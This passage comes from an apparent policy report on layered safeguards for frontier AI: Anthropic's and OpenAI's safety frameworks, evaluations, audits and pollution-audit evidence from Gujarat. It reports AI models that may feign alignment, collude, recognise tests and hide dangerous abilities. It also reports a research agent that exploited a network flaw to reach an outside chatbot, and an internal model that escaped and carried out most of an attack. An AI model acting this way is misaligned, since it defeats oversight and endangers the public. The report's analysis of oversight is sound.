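They considered seven conditions that could defeat a technique. Developers may be unwilling to spend money or give up performance to use it. AI capabilities may become extreme or rise suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely ("emergent misalignment"). Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Finally, good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. In the table below, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

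| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
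| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that developers can most easily add to today's training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to their shared training process and their reliance on judging an output being easier than producing it. Using all three therefore gives less protection than three techniques that failed independently would. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, since poor carry-over is the only weakness in the table that they clearly share, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined.

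Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reasoning from published research, without running the techniques side by side. For example, they give human feedback a "yes" under capability jumps because people can't reliably rate claims they can't check. Some of the judgments are close calls. In their discussion, Dung and Mai write that AIs trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, although their table lists the technique as free of both problems. They also discuss high capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI, but mark this "unclear" in the table. They call the analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete.

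Two safeguards can also share a weakness without always failing together. Suppose a sudden jump in capabilities has a 10 percent chance of happening, and each of two techniques has a 20 percent chance of failing, but only if it happens. Each technique then fails 2 percent of the time overall. If the jump affects them separately, both fail 0.4 percent of the time. If they always fail in the same cases, both fail 2 percent of the time. A yes-or-no table can't distinguish these possibilities. But even 0.4 percent is ten times the 0.04 percent that comes from multiplying 2 percent by 2 percent. Safeguards that work separately can still fail together too often because the same conditions are hard for both.

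### What carries over to laws and institutions

Dung and Mai left monitoring, evaluations and governance out of their comparison, but thought these could be valuable layers because they differ so much from training techniques. Shared weaknesses matter for laws as well as for technical filters. If one cause can defeat both an audit and a regulator, adding a third body with the same weakness won't help much.

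*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, argues that defense in depth requires safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or belief doesn't defeat them all. The same principle applies to a regime for frontier developers. A second auditor who reads the same test records adds a second judgment but no new observation. A government laboratory that runs its own tests adds both. If only the company can decide what to do about the results, neither the auditor nor the laboratory adds independent authority.

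However, fully separating the safeguards in a legal regime would do harm. Engineers can put two pumps in different rooms without losing anything, but auditors need information from the company's evaluations. The practical aim is for each safeguard to have at least one source of information that the others do not control.

Failure rates transfer least well from engineering to regulation. Engineers can test a valve many times, whereas an audit regime may face only a handful of serious cases in a decade. People also change their behaviour when the rules change, as the removal example showed, so a failure rate measured under one set of rules may not hold under another. The beta-factor model also doesn't account for deliberate evasion, and a company that wants to avoid a duty may look for a gap in the law.

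### Shared causes in AI regimes

The most important shared cause of failure is probably the evaluation, because developers, auditors and officials all rely on its results. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, all three can do their work honestly and still let the model through.

Tests can miss an ability if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two settings, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose that in the invented pathogen case, the model had recognised the biology study as a test and given vague answers. The two groups of volunteers would have done about equally well. The company would not have had to add the filters promised in its framework, the auditor would have found that the company kept its word, and the published summary would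 have been accurate. If tests miss an ability this way in 5 percent of dangerous cases, safeguards that act only on the scores will miss at least that 5 percent, however many safeguards there are.

Other components depend less on test scores. Incident reports and lawsuits start from events in the world, and whistleblowers report what they see at work. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has detected a test. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic began studying models' internal workings for this purpose in 2025, though such methods are not yet common or known to be as effective as other evaluations. Sharing evaluations also has an advantage, because a better test immediately improves every component that uses it.

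Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same legal definition. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Khan (2026) annotated it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Khan points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. If a court read the term narrowly, a company could have no duty to test for a danger, and an employee who reported that danger could lose protection. The blueprint does list the kinds of risk that companies should evaluate, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't say how serious a risk must be to count.

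Khan calls measurement the blueprint's "keystone dependency". The evaluations, transparency reports, danger thresholds and audits would all depend on agreed methods for measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development, and these don't exist yet. The blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, develop these methods with the companies. The center would also evaluate models, write standards and certify private assessors. Khan observes that these tasks need the same few experts, so one staff shortage could weaken them all. Developers could even release a model without penalty if the center missed its deadline for evaluating it.

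Laws that share a definition can fail together even when the definition is precise. SB 53 defines reportable incidents in detail, but New York and Illinois use the same categories, so an event like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported under all three laws. The three also share a computation threshold, so none of them covers a dangerous model trained with slightly less computation. The lower European threshold would cover many of those models. Identical laws are easier for companies to follow, but a second state's law doesn't help where the shared definitions leave a gap.

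A company's culture can cause several of its safeguards to fail together. INSAG-10 lists safety culture among the conditions that every level of defense needs, and a frontier developer's safeguards need it too. The manager who told the engineer to ignore the missing filters could also rush the biology tests and delay an incident report. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may face some of the same pressures.

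### Can an extra safeguard reduce safety?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons accidents and the guarding of nuclear sites, argued that adding backups can make a system less safe. Backups may share a fault and so give less protection than people expect. They also make the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. And people may take less care when they believe someone else will catch their mistakes.

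A shared fault alone only makes the extra safeguard less useful. Adding a safeguard reduces safety only if it also creates a new danger or weakens an existing protection. Extra guards at a nuclear site can create a new danger, because any of them might be a thief. In an AI regime, each outside laboratory that receives a copy of a model's weights is another place where someone could steal them. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, five copies would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one theft. Outside testers can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's computers. Knight and Leveson likewise note that redundancy can make hardware less reliable, because it adds components that can fail.

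People's tendency to rely on the next check is harder to design away. Supporters of the proposal to buy programs from hobbyists openly expected the vote between versions to make up for careless work. INSAG-10 guards against this reliance with a rule that plans for managing an accident may not excuse poor design at earlier levels. A safety framework could similarly bar the developer from using an auditor's later review of the results as a reason to test less.

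The beta-factor model gives a rough sense of how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose one safeguard fails 10 percent of the time and a second like it is added, with a fifth of failures sharing a cause. If the people responsible for both then relaxed, each safeguard would have to fail about 27 percent of the time before the pair was no better than the original one. If half of the failures shared a cause, 18 percent would be enough. A second safeguard would therefore do net harm only if people became much less careful. Sagan's cases show that this kind of carelessness occurs in real organisations, but not how often its effects are that large.

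Money spent on one safeguard also can't be spent on another. An intelligent attacker may get through any number of weak defenses with little extra effort, as a state's hackers might get through several consumer security programs, so one strong defense may be worth more against such an attacker than many weak ones. Defense in depth adds barriers because even a very good one sometimes fails, and it was never meant to justify worse barriers, but a limited budget can still force a choice between better safeguards and more of them. Suppose the same money could buy either one safeguard that fails 2 percent of the time or two that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the two are independent, they fail together 1 percent of the time and are the better purchase. If a fifth of their failures share a cause, they fail together 2.6 percent of the time, and the single strong safeguard is better.

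INSAG-10 still gives a reason to prefer several moderately reliable safeguards. They fail often enough for engineers to learn their failure rates from experience, whereas the failure rate of a single, extremely reliable safeguard is very hard to check. This argument also depends on independence. If the safeguards are not fully independent, each has to be more reliable, and its failure rate becomes harder to observe. A government choosing between a better evaluation and a second audit based on the existing evaluation would therefore need to know how often that evaluation misses a danger that the second auditor could find some other way.

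## What are evaluations worth if nothing has to follow from them?

An evaluation prevents harm only if somebody acts differently because of the result. If a company would release its model regardless of the results, the tests can help only by informing people outside the company who can act. In the hypothetical pathogen case, the biology team's scores protected nobody until the company built the filters it had promised in its safety framework.

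Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew part of it in February 2026. It now relies more on telling the public about risks and less on binding itself to act on them.

### From a test result to a pause

Frontier developers connect tests to action through if-then commitments, in which they promise that if a model reaches a specified level of ability, they will have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework built this way, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

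A complete commitment has four steps. The developer tests the model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability described in advance. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds the matching safeguards. If it can't add them in time, it pauses, meaning it stops training the model or holds back the release.

| Missing step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
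| Test | Nobody learns of the ability | A model recognises the test and hides what it can do |
| Threshold | Staff decide what a score means after they have seen it | Anthropic's models pass quick biology tests that prove neither high nor low risk |
| Safeguard | The company knows of a danger but has not decided how to respond | Anthropic left its safeguards for later levels mostly undefined |
| Pause | The company may go ahead although the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |

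Each step relies on the one before it, so their success rates multiply. Suppose that ten models have a dangerous ability, tests reveal it in eight, and the company always responds with adequate safeguards. The framework then protects the public from eight models. It protects the public from four if the company responds half the time, and from none if the company never responds. A perfect test would protect the public from two more models if the company always responds, but from no more if it never does. Evaluations and the duty to act on them are therefore complements by the criterion given earlier.

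A stricter promise to pause can also make the testing less honest. A pause is expensive, so a company that has promised one has a reason not to conclude that its model has crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

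The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

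The second version, from October 2024, changed the testing as well. Anthropic replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or set off alarms too early. It also lengthened the usual interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of well. In its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the rules it broke in the first year. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses created minimal risk at most.

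Anthropic's reasons for the looser rules are plausible, but the change made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that a company missed a deadline by three days, but far fewer people can judge its argument about how far a model is from a threshold.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that the 2024 policy covered only security against outsiders stealing a model's weights. The original policy had aimed at "containment", which includes preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's control. The critique also pointed out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and that Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

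In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from theft. Even if that is correct, a company that writes its own standard can meet it partly by narrowing it.

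The commitment did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, says the ASL-3 requirement led it to develop accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers. It applied the safeguards although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and if-then commitments are supposed to produce results like this.

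### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. The table compares it, with its later amendments, to the versions of 2024 and 2025.

| Subject | 2024 and 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied promise to pause, with an exception for careless rivals | No general promise; Anthropic may pause if it chooses |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with stricter levels to follow | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
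| Security against theft by states | A commitment, under the name ASL-4 | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the two |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future plans | Broad standards for later levels | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

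Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) requires a Risk Report to describe the dangers Anthropic considered, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and to explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the absolute risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

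Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust can also ask for a review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

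The policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but this does not necessarily involve delay.

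Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. These are the conditions of a race, and Anthropic has kept its freedom to decide what to do in them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Audits of other companies could supply some of that information, so an audit requirement for OpenAI or Google could make one of Anthropic's own promises apply.

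Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026:

- Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 gave the trust its power to request outside reviews, along with a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
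- Version 3.4 revised the automated-research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something. It also reduced the minimum audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

None of these restored the promise to pause. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

The repeated changes to the automated-research threshold matter because the promises to delay and the outside review of redacted reports both depend on it, so a mistake in its definition could leave several protections unused at once. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate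 further. Automation that only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down does not count. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do, which makes it a collective action problem. If one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

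Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful developer's model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's would add 5. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from about 6 points to 5. The pause does net harm only if it raises the rival's contribution above 6, perhaps because nobody is pressing the rival to adopt better safeguards. But Anthropic's promise to pause applied when its own safeguards were not ready, and its model might then add 5 points too. In that case, a pause would do net harm only if it more than doubled the rival's risk. The argument against pausing is therefore weakest when the company's own model is most dangerous. Anthropic could answer that a company that falls behind may also lose its influence over every later model.

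In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains how that influence is supposed to work. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, though he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which shows little about how much influence Anthropic would lose in a pause of a few months.

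Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its case is weak if it is unsure whether its model has crossed one. Meanwhile, US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.

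A single company may also be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, against the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

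The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous enough to cross a threshold, because crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund summarise this argument, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sets it out at more length.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten dangerous models, tests reveal the ability in eight. A company that must pause admits it in only four cases and acts on all four. Without the duty to pause, the company admits all eight. Removing the duty then protects the public better only if the company acts on more than four. Candour has some value of its own, because outsiders learn about eight dangerous models instead of four. Nobody has measured how often companies suppress such findings, or how often they act on them when they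 don't have to.

Anthropic's removal of a safety threshold in 2026 fits both its own explanation and a less flattering one. On February 10, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold. The threshold may have been too vague to keep, but Anthropic was also close to having to give the public a full argument that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised.

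### What critics make of it

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. By pausing, Anthropic would have shown that it took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice, which might have moved others to act. Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would have the same effect.

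Some critics are less worried about this than others, partly because they never thought a pause likely and partly because Anthropic's old promise had an exception. Other people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some now trust its remaining promises less. People still disagree about how strong the promise was. Karnofsky writes of "implied" commitments, while others insist that Anthropic had committed itself more firmly than it now suggests.

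Anthropic could have kept more binding rules without risking its position in the race. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. Neither would force the company to stop for long. Williams and Freund also feared that companies which had copied Anthropic's original framework would copy its retreat from binding rules without adding the new reports. They wrote that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. Amodei has since done more, proposing legislation in November 2026 that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the speed of AI development. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

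Williams and Freund's initial reaction was "rather negative", but they came to a more favourable view. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could withdraw the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now reports on some models it uses only internally.

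Their comparison depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its word. If there was a fair chance that it would have, the old promise was worth more than they think. A promise can also influence a company that might break it, because managers who want to avoid an embarrassing choice will start on the safeguards early. Anthropic says ASL-3 worked in much this way.

### Can disclosure replace the promise?

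A Risk Report can reduce risk only if its readers act on it. Employees could object to a decision, the trust could put pressure on the board, or a legislator could use the report to argue for a law. Each needs enough information to see the problem, grounds to believe the report, and some power over the company. The promise to pause was an instruction to Anthropic's own managers, so it did not need an outside reader. Disclosure therefore depends on more parts of the regime than the promise did.

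Credibility is the weakest point. Anthropic chooses its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out, and outside review is compulsory only under narrow conditions. At least 200 employees do receive the reports unredacted, and Anthropic protects staff who report that it has broken the policy. But an employee is in a weaker position when the company has described a serious risk accurately and decided to accept it, because that breaks no rule.

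Public goals like those in the Roadmap can evidently move work forward without being binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, and finished in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. But Anthropic picked this goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require giving up a release.

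Holding back a model is a harder test, and Anthropic did this on November 30, 2026, when it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Version 3.4 contains no general rule that would have required the delay, so a company can apparently pause without having promised to.

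The delay still differs from what the old policy implied. It covers the general release of advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and stopping a release is easier than stopping training. An outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and has no published standard for judging when it should end. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One rise can have many causes, but it suggests that investors did not think a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its competitive position.

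### How other companies treat their rivals

OpenAI has kept more of the if-then structure. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while it develops the model. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

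This framework also depends on what rivals do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. When it announced the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

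Google DeepMind took a related position when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

All three companies thus make some of their conduct depend on competitors, but their defaults differ. OpenAI promises strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless. Since version 3.0, Anthropic promises less and will do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. If a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its default applies, so OpenAI would keep its stronger safeguards and Anthropic's stronger promises would not take effect.

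If each company may relax its promises because another has, one careless developer can weaken the promises of all the others. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, made a similar point. It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, without government oversight, that could start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards would help each company predict what the others will do, but they would remove the reason for letting companies relax their promises only if a company could also find out when a rival had broken the standards.

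### An if-then commitment in use

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its framework defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

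OpenAI acted on a result it could not rule out instead of waiting for proof that might have come too late. Anthropic had treated its biology results with the same caution in 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

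In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. OpenAI later released it with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, described in the company's *Safety overview*. The test result had led to a threshold decision, which led to safeguards and a delay before release. A leading company did this on its own and at considerable cost, which weakens the claim that competition makes such commitments impossible to keep. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and the delay lasted only weeks, so it is still unknown whether a company would hold a model back for a year.

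Besides the threshold, OpenAI gives the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down. Astra played no part in that attack. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and had not classed as Critical, did most of it. The framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so its strictest rules did not cover the model that got out.

OpenAI has since moved towards safeguards that do not depend on a model crossing a threshold. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarises the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*.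 Frontier models train without internet access because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

Under an if-then commitment, the ordinary rules apply until someone shows that the model is dangerous, whereas a review at each stage keeps the model where it is until someone shows that moving it is safe enough. If the test results are ambiguous, the model therefore stays at its current stage, and nobody can avoid the basic safeguards by declining to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Staff who want to release a model still have an incentive to be optimistic, because they want it to pass the review.

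A quick warning also needs a quick response. On September 20 a research agent used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. In August the company had said staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now stops the work automatically and alerts security staff.

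### When the law enforces a company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a test result can have a legal consequence, but mostly one that the developer has chosen. The developer can later remove a promise from its framework, which also removes the legal duty to keep it. It doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

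The law therefore gives a developer that could be sued over an ambitious promise a reason to promise less, or to put the promise in another document. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework, and states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles requirements such as those of SB 53 outside that policy. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent in May 2026 to cover Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

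Because of this separation, Anthropic's February rewrite did not by itself change what California could require of it. For the same reason, the promise to pause had little legal protection even before the rewrite. A prosecutor might argue that a company's voluntary policy is really part of its framework under SB 53, but Anthropic's division of the documents is designed to keep the two separate.

The legal documents sometimes cover more than the voluntary ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these. Similarly, critics complained in 2025 that OpenAI had made its mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary, but harmful manipulation is now one of the risks in OpenAI's legal framework, as it is in the European Code of Practice.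 In both cases the law limits how far a company can narrow the range of risks it addresses, though California lets the company decide how strict to be about each.

The European Code also preserves a form of the pause. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves. California's SB 53 supports disclosure by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A dishonest Risk Report could break that rule even if the policy behind it is voluntary, but the rule doesn't prevent a company from accepting a grave risk and reporting it honestly.

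In the pathogen case, the company switched off its filters for some customers for three weeks. If it had promised the filters in its legal framework, the attorney general could sue. If the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy, the auditor could still report the breach, but the state probably could not sue over it under SB 53.

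## What do audits need in order to work?

In the pathogen case, the auditor found that the company had switched off its filters for some customers. She could call this a breach because the company had promised the filters in its safety framework, and she could discover it because the company showed her its records. She also had to be willing to report it, even though the company was paying her and might not hire her again. Her report then made people safer only if someone acted on it.

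An audit therefore relies on other parts of the regime for four things:

- a standard to check against, which for AI is usually the developer's own framework
- access to test results, internal documents and staff
- an auditor who does not lose by reporting bad news
- a consequence for the company when the report is bad

Legally required audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028, so the best evidence on these needs comes from other industries.

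### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. If a plant broke the rules, the board could close it or cut off its electricity.

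The reports were still mostly worthless. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken. The board barely reviewed the reports because it didn't believe them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

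Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, picked at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
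- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms.

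About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

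Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board also punished large violations much more harshly than small ones. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10 percent where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have risked a severe penalty. This suggests that audits depend on penalties, although the researchers did not vary the penalties to test it.

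### Which reform made the difference?

The experiment can't show which of the four reforms mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately. They compared plants that had all the reforms with plants that had none, and a test for complements also needs plants that have only some of them.

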